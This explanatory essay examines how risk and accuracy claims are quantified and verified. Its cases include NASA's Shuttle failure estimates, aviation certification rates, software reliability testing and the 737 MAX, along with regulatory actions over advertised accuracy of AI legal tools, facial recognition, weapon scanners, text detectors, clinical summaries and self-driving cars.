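Jones traces the history of the one in 100,000 figure in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*. NASA needed a risk estimate because a Shuttle was due to launch Galileo, a space probe that carried plutonium. The first study found that solid boosters failed about once in 40 launches, but NASA decided to assume one in 1,000, or even one in 10,000. The Air Force complained that the study had gathered failure data and then disregarded it, "apparently per sponsor direction". NASA's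 Johnson Space Center then did its own analysis and assigned booster failure a probability of one in 100,000.

That figure covered one cause of disaster, but Feynman reported the same number for the loss of the whole vehicle. The managers may not have agreed on a single estimate. Bryan O'Connor, a later director of Shuttle operations, gave the earlier figure as one in 10,000 in the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*.

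NASA's managers had some reason to distrust pessimistic calculations. According to Jones, an analysis during the Apollo programme put its chance of success below 5%. NASA's administrator feared that the numbers "could do irreparable harm" and stopped the work. Apollo then landed six crews on the Moon and brought them all home. This success seemed to show that careful design mattered more than statistics, but it didn't justify a risk estimate as low as one in 100,000.

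Engineers disagreed with each other too. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the Shuttle's main engines, estimated the engines' failure probability at one in 10,000. Engineers at NASA's Marshall center said one in 300, an independent consultant said one or two in 100, and NASA's managers said one in 100,000. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three of those failures came in the second half. Feynman guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. A mission used each engine for about 500 seconds, so his guess amounted to one surprise in 500 missions per engine, not counting problems NASA already knew about.

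### Why a safe return did not prove a margin

Hot gas had eroded O-rings on earlier flights, and the Shuttle had come back each time. In an experiment, an O-ring did not fail until it was cut to a certain depth. In one case the gas had eroded a ring to a third of that depth, and officials described this as a safety factor of three.

Feynman thought NASA had misused the term "safety factor." A bridge designed to hold three times its expected load has a safety factor of three. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing. The designers had not meant the Shuttle's O-rings to erode at all. No one understood why erosion was worse on some flights than others, so no one could rule out erosion three times as deep on the next flight. Feynman compared relying on past flights to playing Russian roulette, where surviving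 the first shot is little comfort for the next.

NASA's mathematical model of the erosion was a curve fitted to data without an understanding of the physics. Some measurements were twice the predicted value and others were half.

Feynman found the same habit in NASA's handling of the main engines. The original rule allowed an engine to run for a given time only if two sample engines had lasted twice as long. When cracks appeared in some turbine blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA made 1,375 seconds the limit, which removed the factor of two. It then proposed to count only a broken blade as a failure, a definition under which no engine had ever failed.

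The 24 successful flights before Challenger were weak evidence of safety. By the rule of three, they support an upper bound on the risk of about one loss in eight flights. If the true risk had been one in 100, NASA would still have had a 79% chance of 24 successes in a row.

Feynman thought the managers might have given their figure to reassure the government and keep NASA's funding, or might have believed it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose work Jones summarises, later concluded that the managers had followed NASA's rules and sincerely thought the O-ring risk acceptable. In either case, outsiders relied on the assurance. Christa McAuliffe, a schoolteacher, was among the dead, and Feynman's most serious complaint was that NASA had encouraged ordinary citizens to fly as if the Shuttle were as safe as an airliner.

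### What 135 flights showed

The Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011. NASA lost two vehicles, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, or about one in every 68 flights. If the engineers' estimate of one in 100 had been right for every flight, the chance of two or more losses would have been 39%. At one in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million.

NASA later recalculated the risk of each flight using what it had learned in thirty years. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) reports that the risk hardly improved over the first 25 flights, then fell in steps after the two accidents had exposed its main causes. *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015) gives the study's estimates as one in 12 for the first flight and one in 90 for one of the last. A news report on collectSPACE gives slightly different figures for the early years, with one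 in nine for the first nine flights and one in ten for the next 16. At those odds, NASA had only a 7% chance of completing 24 flights without a loss, so either it was lucky or the study overstates the early risk.

The engineers had therefore probably been too optimistic as well. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) estimate in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* that the real risk just before Challenger was about five times what a detailed analysis would have shown then. Such an analysis would have omitted or underrated the two mechanisms that destroyed Challenger and Columbia. If the true risk was one in ten, an honest and thorough team would have reported about one in 50, which is a serious error but much smaller than the managers'.

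The risk could also rise without anyone noticing. Benjamin and colleagues report that when NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank, to comply with a workplace-safety directive, more debris struck the vehicle and the risk of losing a crew rose by about 80%. Columbia was lost after a piece of insulating foam from its fuel tank punctured the wing.

### What "extremely improbable" means for an airliner

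Aviation regulators ask for a far lower probability of failure than any that NASA's managers gave. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft in the United States, and manufacturers can follow its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) to show that an airliner's systems are safe enough. In that document, the acceptable probability of each failure depends on how much harm the failure would do.

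| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted likelihood | Upper limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | Remote | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 1 in a billion |

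The European Union Aviation Safety Agency uses the same terms and limits for large aircraft. The limits are approximate, and the FAA may accept a calculated probability of three in a billion as "on the order of" one in a billion.

The figure of one in a billion comes from a calculation about whole aircraft. Early jets had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in their systems caused about a tenth of those. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which allowed one such accident per ten million hours. As the International Federation of Airworthiness explains, they then assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could kill, a convenient round number, and divided the allowance among them. This limited each failure to one occurrence per billion flight hours.

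"Extremely improbable" is also defined in words, as a failure that no aircraft of the type should ever experience. For a very successful model, a failure can meet the numerical definition but not this one. If 5,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for thirty years, they accumulate 450 million hours. A failure with a probability of one in a billion per hour would have a 36% chance of happening at least once in that time.

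Still, the phrase is much more informative than "practically eliminated", because a reader can look up the number, the unit and the kind of harm. The claim is also explicitly limited to aircraft built, operated and maintained as approved.

Manufacturers support the figure by reasoning from the aircraft's design. The FAA gives the example of a catastrophe that requires two failures. One is hidden, and the chance that it is already present is one in 1,000. The other occurs once in a million flight hours. Multiplying the two probabilities gives one in a billion per flight hour. As with reactors, the multiplication is valid only if no single cause can produce both failures.

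The FAA generally considers such a calculation insufficient on its own because the analysis is too uncertain, and it asks manufacturers to justify their assumptions and data. It also normally refuses to accept that any single failure is extremely improbable, so designers must assume that each part will break and show that the aircraft survives.

### Why no one can test for one in a billion

By the rule of three, supporting a rate of one in a billion would take a clean record of three billion flight hours. One aircraft flying day and night would need about 340,000 years to reach that total. The fleet of 5,000 would need 200 years, much longer than any of its aircraft would stay in service.

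Engineers can test each mechanical part separately and multiply the probabilities. Software is harder to assess because it does not wear out. A mistake is there from the first day and causes a failure whenever a combination of inputs that triggers it occurs.

Four identical computers on the Shuttle checked each other's results, so that three could outvote a faulty one. In September 1981, Orr recounts, a crew was practising an emergency landing in a simulator when all four froze at the same moment. They ran the same program, so they all made the same error. A fifth computer with different software took over. The faulty program had already flown on the first mission. Feynman judged NASA's software checking to be of the highest quality, yet over the next 25 years people found more than 300 errors that were already in the software when Challenger flew.

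In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli asked whether any kind of testing could establish the required rates. They considered a system that should fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour missions. If it exactly met that target, testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait an average of 114 years, and a single failure would still give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

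Butler and Finelli then considered whether developers could use the trend in a program's errors. Failures become rarer as developers fix bugs, so a curve fitted to the results might predict the failure rate after the last fix. They tried this with data from six experimental programs. In one, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. On that trend, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Across the six programs, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates assume that the trends continue far beyond the data.

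Separate teams could instead write several versions of the program, so that a mistake in one would not disable the others. This works only if the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli point to experiments that cast doubt on this independence, because different programmers may make mistakes in the same places. Proving that the versions fail independently at such low rates would take as much testing as proving the final failure rate directly.

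Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by Bayesian reasoning, which combines what someone believed before a test with the results. Suppose an engineer starts with no idea of a program's failure rate and watches it run for *t* hours without failing. On a common way of representing such ignorance, the chance that it will survive another *s* hours is:

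*t* / (*t* + *s*)

After 1,000 clean hours, the program has a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000, and about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving a billion.

An engineer who starts with more knowledge can reach a stronger conclusion, but the test adds little to it. Suppose the engineer thinks the failure rate is equally likely to be one in a billion per hour or one in 100,000 per hour. After 10,000 hours without a failure, more than a year of continuous running, the probability of the lower rate rises from 50% to only 52.5%, because a program with the higher rate would usually run that long without failing too.

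The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible. It lets manufacturers show instead that they specified, wrote and checked the software with great care, and it expects more care where a failure would do more harm. Such care is good evidence that mistakes are rare, but it doesn't give a failure rate.

### The 737 MAX: a calculation that assumed the pilots would cope

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157. In both cases a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and a program called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two such sensors at a time. Boeing had added the program because the model's larger engines changed how the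 aircraft handled at steep angles.

During certification, Boeing classified a mistaken activation of MCAS as "major" in normal flight and as "hazardous" only in an extreme manoeuvre. Because it did not classify the failure as catastrophic, the rule against single failures did not apply, and a design that depended on one sensor could pass.

The classification assumed that pilots would notice the unwanted movement within seconds, pull the nose back up, and use an existing procedure to switch off the motor if the movement continued. Boeing had not told them that MCAS existed. It tested the assumption in a simulator by moving the tail surface as MCAS would. But the US National Transportation Safety Board found in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019) that these tests did not include the faulty sensor.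 On the real flights, the sensor also set off a vibrating control column and warnings about speed and altitude, so the crews had to diagnose several apparent problems at once.

Indonesia's investigators concluded in their final report of October 2019 that Boeing's assumptions about pilots followed industry guidelines but were wrong. Under those assumptions, the single sensor had met every certification requirement. A US House committee was harsher, reporting in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that Boeing already had contrary evidence. In a 2012 simulator session, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, compared with the roughly four seconds the guideline allowed, and considered the result catastrophic.

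The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. That crew, who happened to have a third pilot in the cockpit, switched off the motor and landed safely.

The risk depended heavily on the assumption. Suppose 400 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year, and a "major" failure occurs at its permitted limit of once in 100,000 hours. The fleet would have 12 such failures a year. If every crew recovers, no one dies. If one crew in ten does not, the fleet would have more than one crash a year, whereas the limit for a catastrophic failure would allow one in about 800 years. This kind of mistake is called an argument failure, because it lies in the reasoning behind the calculation, while the arithmetic is correct in both cases.

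After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. It warned pilots and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Regulators grounded the planes only after the second crash. Boeing then changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once per event.

In 2020 Congress told the FAA to make manufacturers document failures and pilots' response times more clearly, and the 2024 guidance reflects this. Manufacturers should consult pilots and human-factors specialists, and consider what happens if a crew responds late or wrongly. But the FAA still considers it infeasible to put a probability on crew error. If the warnings are recognisable and the workload is not excessive, a manufacturer may assume that the crew will respond correctly.

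## "Hallucination-free" and "zero bias": accuracy claims for commercial AI products

Anyone with access to an AI product can test its accuracy by asking it questions and checking the answers, whereas no one can watch an airliner for three billion hours. In 2024 and 2025, researchers and American regulators compared the advertised accuracy of several AI products with the evidence. Some sellers had promised perfect accuracy, and others had advertised a specific figure.

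### Legal research tools

Language models sometimes make things up, which the industry calls hallucination. One New York lawyer faced sanctions for citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two companies that dominate American legal research, then released AI tools. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". A Thomson Reuters executive said the company's Westlaw tool "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero".

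Both companies used retrieval-augmented generation. The software first searches a legal database for documents relevant to the question, then passes them to a language model, which uses them to write an answer. The answer can be wrong because the search returned the wrong documents or because the model misinterpreted relevant ones.

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three of these tools with 202 questions. Eighty were general legal questions, some from bar exams. Another 70 concerned law that varies between courts or had recently changed, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers registered the questions publicly before the test, so they could not pick the ones that made the tools look bad. They graded every answer by hand. A grader who had not seen the original grades re-graded 48 answers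 and agreed on 85%.

An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support what it said. An answer was incomplete if the tool refused to reply or gave no source for its main points. The last column of the table leaves out incomplete answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
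| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | 45% |

All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, a general-purpose model that the researchers ran without a legal database. But the ranking of the three depends on the denominator. Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate of 17% of questions only because it so often failed to give a complete answer. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which left more room for mistakes. The gap between those two would probably be smaller if errors were counted per statement.

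Some of the errors were hard to spot. In one answer, Lexis+ AI presented a ruling as good law and cited the case that had overturned it as support. The citation was real and the link worked, so the answer was "hallucination-free" in the sense that LexisNexis could defend. When Magesh and colleagues asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, the tool offered a real case by someone else. They point out that if a real citation with a working link is enough, a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* would also be free of hallucinations.

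LexisNexis confirmed the narrower meaning when it released a second version of the tool in 2024, writing that it promised hallucination-free linked citations, "not perfection." Thomson Reuters executives were less consistent about what "hallucination" meant. One seemed to use the word only for invented cases and laws, while another applied it to any answer that sounds plausible but is completely false.

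The narrow promise has some value, since a lawyer who relies on it should at least avoid citing a nonexistent case. But one user reported in 2024 that Lexis+ AI had cited cases from 2025. Few people reading an advertisement would guess that a "hallucination-free" answer can still be wrong.

The questions were deliberately hard, so a law firm might see fewer errors in its daily work. Magesh and colleagues accept this and do not offer their rates as estimates for ordinary use. But a single false answer is enough to disprove "hallucination-free" in its usual sense. The rates also describe the products as they were in spring 2024, and the researchers noticed that answers from Lexis+ AI in particular were changing even during the study.

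Outsiders could test these tools only if the seller gave them access. Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to its main Westlaw tool, so the first version of the study covered only Ask Practical Law AI, which searches a much smaller collection of articles. The company granted access after those results came out, and the Westlaw tool hallucinated nearly twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

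### Evidence before the advertisement

Under the substantiation rule in American advertising law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the country's consumer protection agency, expects a company to have evidence for a factual claim when it makes the claim. A company that lacked adequate grounds for a claim has broken this rule even if the claim turns out to be true, so the FTC can object to an advertisement without showing that the product fails.

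The FTC brought a case against IntelliVision, whose facial recognition software lets people unlock a home security system with their face. According to *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, the company promised on its website that the software had "zero gender or racial bias" because it was trained on "millions of faces", and that it "cannot be fooled by a photo or video image".

The FTC alleged that IntelliVision had no tests to support its claim about bias. The company had tested whether photos could fool the software, but not enough to support an unqualified claim. It had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people and used technology to create variants of those images. It had also submitted its algorithms to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government laboratory whose published results showed that error rates differed by sex and region of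 birth.

*Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) explains how the rule treats an undefined word. Ferguson declined to decide whether "bias" means unequal error rates or depends on something else, such as what the developers intended or how carefully they worked. Because IntelliVision had not said which meaning it intended, in his view it needed evidence for every reasonable one, including equal error rates. Under this rule, leaving "bias" undefined increases what an advertiser has to prove, even though vague wording usually protects the speaker.

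On Ferguson's reading, no test could have supported "zero". If the software wrongly rejected 1% of men and 1% of women in tests of 10,000 attempts per group, the true rates could still differ by about 0.3 percentage points in either direction (the 95% margin of error). The company could truthfully advertise that its tests found no difference and would probably have detected one much larger than 0.3 points.

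IntelliVision settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* bars it for 20 years from advertising the accuracy or fairness of its facial recognition software unless it already has competent and reliable tests. It must record how it did each test, how many images and different people it used, and anything that "calls into question or contradicts the results". The FTC finalized the order in January 2025 by a 5–0 vote.

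### Evolv: "all weapons" and the price of sensitivity

Evolv sells scanners that people walk through at the entrances of schools, stadiums and hospitals. By late 2024 they were in more than 800 American schools. The FTC alleged that Evolv advertised the scanners as detecting all weapons and ignoring harmless belongings, so nobody would have to empty their pockets.

These two promises conflict because a more sensitive scanner catches more knives but also stops more people carrying laptops and water bottles. In October 2022 a student was stabbed with a seven-inch knife that a scanner had reportedly missed. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. Judging such a scanner therefore requires knowing its detection rate and its false alarm rate at the same setting.

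Even "a 50% false alarm rate" is ambiguous unless it is clear what the 50% is a percentage of. If half of all harmless visitors set off the alarm, a school with 1,000 pupils would have about 500 needless searches every morning. If instead half of all alarms were false, and the scanner caught two weapons that pupils brought in, the school would have only two needless searches.

Evolv promoted a test report from the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, at the University of Southern Mississippi, as the work of a "fully independent third party". According to Ferguson's statement, the FTC alleged that Evolv had helped design the experiment and had worked with the center to remove negative information from the report. NBC Chicago reported that the public version was 25 pages long and that Evolv withheld a 52-page version, which gave a detection rate of 58% for knives. In that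 test, the scanner detected most guns but missed two very small handguns on two attempts.

The FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) sets out the settlement, which a federal court approved on 5 December 2024. Evolv may not make claims about detection, false alarms or savings on staff unless it has sound evidence when it makes them. It also had to let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. The company neither admitted nor denied the allegations. According to PYMNTS, a business news site, Evolv replied that the FTC had not challenged the technology's fundamental effectiveness. That is compatible with the complaint, because a scanner can be useful without detecting every weapon.

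### Accurate to 98%, but on which text?

A specific percentage can be just as hard to interpret as "all" or "zero", though it looks more modest. Workado sold a tool that judged whether a person or an AI had written a text, and advertised it as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged in *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) that Workado had no reliable evidence for the figure. Workado had not built the underlying model, and Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends* reports that the company had not tested whether its tool was that accurate. The model's developers had trained it on abstracts of scholarly articles, but Workado's customers mostly gave it marketing text. Its accuracy on non-academic text was about 53%.

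That comparison shows a large gap between claim and performance, but the 53% is ambiguous. The FTC's analysis describes it as the accuracy on AI-generated text, whereas the agency's press release describes it as the accuracy on general-purpose content. Truth in Advertising, a consumer group, called the result "a hair better than a coin toss", which is fair if the test mixed human and AI writing in equal parts. If the test used only AI writing, the tool missed 47% of it, and a buyer would still need to know how often it flagged human writing as AI-generated. A detector that flags 53% of AI text has some use if it flags only 1% of human text, but none if it flags 53% of human text as well.

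Even a true figure of 98% could mislead a teacher. Suppose AI wrote 50 of 1,000 essays, and the tool correctly classifies 98% of the AI essays and 98% of the human ones. It would flag 49 AI essays and 19 human ones, so 28% of the students with flagged essays would be innocent.

The FTC finalized its order against Workado in August 2025. The company must have evidence before it makes a claim about such a tool, keep that evidence, and email eligible customers about the settlement. The version proposed that April also required Workado to describe its evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. This would let customers examine the evidence too, whereas record-keeping mainly helps the regulator.

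### One severe error in 100,000 hospital summaries

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, made the most precise of these claims. Its software drafts summaries of hospital patients' records for doctors and nurses. According to Healthcare Dive, the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000. The two limits are equal, and a hospital cannot tell from the words alone how a critical error differs from a severe one.

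The number of severe errors that a rate of one in 100,000 allows also depends on whether the rate is per summary or per statement. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. For 5.4 million summaries, a per-summary rate allows up to 54 severe errors, while a per-statement rate allows about 1,600 if each summary contains 30 statements.

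If Pieces meant one summary in 100,000, then by the rule of three it could support the claim with about 300,000 summaries that independent reviewers had checked against the patients' records without finding a severe error. That is about one in eighteen of the summaries it had produced, so unlike an aircraft manufacturer, it had enough cases to test the number directly. The obstacle is labour, because at five minutes per summary the checking would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work for one person. If reviewers overlooked a fifth of the severe errors, they would need to check 375,000 summaries without finding any.

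A rate of one in 100,000 is no easier to check than "never" without a definition of "severe", a unit and a description of the test. It is also harder to disprove, because a single hospital is unlikely to check enough summaries to contradict it.

The attorney general of Texas investigated Pieces and in 2024 announced a settlement, which he called the first of its kind. *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, a summary by the law firm Kelley Drye, reports that the state considered Pieces' stated hallucination rate "likely inaccurate" and said the company "may have violated" the state's deceptive trade practices law. Pieces signed an assurance of voluntary compliance, which required no payment. It told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believed it had stated the rate accurately. The agreement lasts five years, though the attorney general can end it after one year if the company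 asks.

Under the agreement, Pieces must clearly explain what its advertised metrics mean or, according to Kelley Drye, have an outside auditor substantiate them. A hospital needs both, because it has to know what Pieces counted as a "severe hallucination" and can only verify the count through a test.

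## Self-driving cars: names, promises and crash rates

Mistakes by self-driving cars are easier to count than mistakes in hospital summaries, because the serious ones injure people and set off airbags. Developers have still offered very different kinds of assurance. Tesla sold driving software for years under names that suggested a car could drive itself. Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, publishes its cars' crash rates and compares them with those of human drivers.

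### "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

Tesla designed Autopilot mainly for highways, while Full Self-Driving (FSD) also handles junctions and city streets. Both require a driver who watches the road and takes over when the software makes a mistake. Yet Tesla had advertised a system designed to make whole trips with no action from the person in the driver's seat.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car makers and dealers, brought a case against Tesla. A judge found the terms "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misleading and recommended a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licence to sell cars. The DMV adopted the finding in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), but gave Tesla time to change its marketing before any suspension. According to Fox Business' *Tesla dodges California license suspension after dropping misleading 'autopilot' marketing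 terms*, the DMV said the cars could not operate autonomously when the advertisements ran and still cannot.

Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla had argued that the DMV had known about the names for years. But Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and added "Supervised" to the name of the other product. In February 2026 the DMV decided that these changes were enough and did not suspend Tesla's licence, according to the Associated Press's *California regulators decide not to suspend Tesla sales in the state* (2026).

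Tesla had never hidden the need for a driver, and its web page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* still warns that the product's features "do not make the vehicle autonomous". But a disclaimer that contradicts a product's name protects the seller better than the buyer, who may remember only the name. A Reuters investigation in Carrier Management (2026) reports that Tesla has often cited such disclaimers when sued over serious accidents. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has also undercut these disclaimers. In November 2025 he told shareholders that Tesla "almost" felt comfortable letting people text while driving and might allow it within a month or two, but six months later it still had not done so.

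The same web page promises "7x fewer major and minor collisions". Other Tesla executives had earlier said that FSD was ten times safer than a human driver. Unlike a name, these multiples can be checked against crash data if the cars have driven far enough.

### How far is far enough?

Deaths from human driving are rare per mile. The United States had 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show convincingly that they match or beat that rate.

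A fleet that never killed anyone would need the fewest miles to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. By the rule of three, it would have to drive 3 divided by the human rate of 0.0000000109 deaths per mile, or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

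Even then, the company would have shown only that its cars were no worse than human drivers. Suppose that they are actually 20% better, with 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles. To demonstrate this, testers must distinguish two similar rates by counting deaths, and the count depends partly on luck. Kalra and Paddock use this formula for the number of miles *n*, where *H* is the human rate and *λ* is the cars' rate:

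*n* = *λ* × (1.645 / (*H* − *λ*))² ≈ 5 billion miles

Over 5 billion miles, cars with the human rate would have about 54 deaths and the better cars about 43. The difference of 11 is just large enough to exceed the normal variation in such a count at 95% confidence. If the better cars happen to record 45 deaths, the test will miss the improvement. It would miss it half the time at this distance. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, testers would have to replace 1.645 with 2.487, which raises the distance to more than 11 billion miles. The hundred cars would need 518 years to drive that far. To have the same chance of detecting a 5% improvement, they would have to drive 215 billion miles.

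Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot establish a car's safety by test-driving it before release, and need other evidence, such as simulations. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion among safety engineers, one contributor accepted the arithmetic but asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day, 250 days a year, would take 14 years to cover 8.8 billion miles. Tesla's customers have already driven 6.5 billion miles with FSD on. But a fleet that large consists of cars on sale, so the test includes their passengers and everyone else on the road.

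Companies can detect a change in the injury rate much sooner than a change in the death rate, because injuries are far more common. They need about 161 million miles of driving to have the same 80% chance of detecting a 20% improvement in the rate of reported injuries.

### What Waymo measures

Waymo has passed that distance. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. For three kinds of crash, Waymo compares its cars' count with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault. The crash counts in the table are calculated from Waymo's published reductions. The 95% intervals allow for chance in Waymo's count but treat the human rate as exact.

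| Outcome | What counts | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | Police record an incapacitating injury or a death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment | An airbag opens in any vehicle involved | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | Anyone involved reportedly suffers an injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

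The figures for human drivers come from police reports and mileage data for the counties where Waymo operates. They cover only passenger vehicles on the types of road that Waymo's cars use, excluding freeways, and give more weight to the districts where those cars drive most. Drivers fail to report many minor crashes, so Waymo corrects the figures by assuming that police never hear of 32% of crashes with injuries. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

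Earlier peer-reviewed studies by Waymo's researchers found similar reductions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two of them. The first covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes. The second covered 56.7 million miles, divided crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. In Waymo's latest data, injury crashes of that type are down by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes are down by only 48%.

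Results for single cities need more care. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, because it had none there. Human drivers would have had about ten in Los Angeles, so Waymo's result there is good evidence of a large improvement. In Atlanta they would have had about two. By the rule of three, having no serious crashes in Atlanta over 8.6 million miles supports an upper bound of 0.35 per million miles, which is higher than the human rate of 0.22. The 100% figure is accurate, but it does not show that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers in Atlanta.

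Waymo gives no separate result for deaths because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant one. Its total mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure assumes no deaths, and Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes. In San Francisco in January 2025, for example, a speeding car ran into a row of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. Waymo counts deaths under "serious injury or worse", so the reduction in that category is encouraging, but a company could in principle prevent many serious injuries without preventing as many deaths. Waymo has also driven too few freeway miles for a statistically significant result on freeways.

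### Safer than which human?

The human drivers in Waymo's comparison include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo defends this choice by saying that these people are on the road, so including them shows how its cars change the current level of risk. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober friend would want a comparison with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody records how many miles those drivers travel.

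The age of the cars also affects the comparison, because newer ones have better safety equipment. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, examined this using insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers overall, and 90% lower than for humans in recent models. So Waymo's advantage does not come mainly from driving newer cars.

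Tesla's figures depend much more on the comparison group. To support its claim of "ten times safer", Tesla compared its rate of crashes in which airbags opened with a national rate of crashes in which at least one vehicle had to be towed. Many tow-away crashes are too mild to trigger an airbag. When a University of Michigan researcher repeated the comparison for Reuters using airbag crashes for both groups, the factor fell to about three. Ten of the 11 traffic-safety researchers who reviewed the method for Carrier Management's report called the statistics misleading marketing. They also objected that the average Tesla is about four years old, while the average American vehicle is nearly thirteen.

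Tesla did not answer Reuters' detailed questions, but in its published method it defends the tow-away data as the closest match in severity among federal sources. It admits that its assumptions may raise or lower the national average, and says that a better comparison is with Teslas that people drive themselves. Tesla is right about this, and its *Article 39*, a filing to European regulators, contains the data. From January to October 2025, Teslas in North America with FSD on had 0.20 crashes that set off airbags or similar restraints per million miles.

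| Teslas that people drive themselves | Crashes per million miles | Multiple of FSD's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Older cars without active safety features | 1.18 | 5.9 |
| Cars with active safety features, such as automatic braking | 0.51 | 2.5 |
| The same cars, adjusted to the mix of roads on which drivers use FSD | 0.39 | 2.0 |

The last adjustment is necessary because 63% of FSD miles were on highways, where crashes are rarer, compared with 46% of miles driven manually in cars with active safety features. Choosing a fairer comparison group reduces the advantage from about six times to two. That would still be a substantial benefit if FSD caused it, but drivers decide when to switch FSD on, and they may take over in heavy rain or confusing traffic. The filing says it does not adjust for weather, traffic or time of day, and describes its results as "observational associations", whereas Tesla's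 public website calls the improvement "clear and undeniable".

Because a human supervises FSD, even a fair version of this comparison could show only that people crash less often with FSD than without it. To judge whether the software alone would be safer than a human driver, one would also need to know how many crashes its supervisors prevented.

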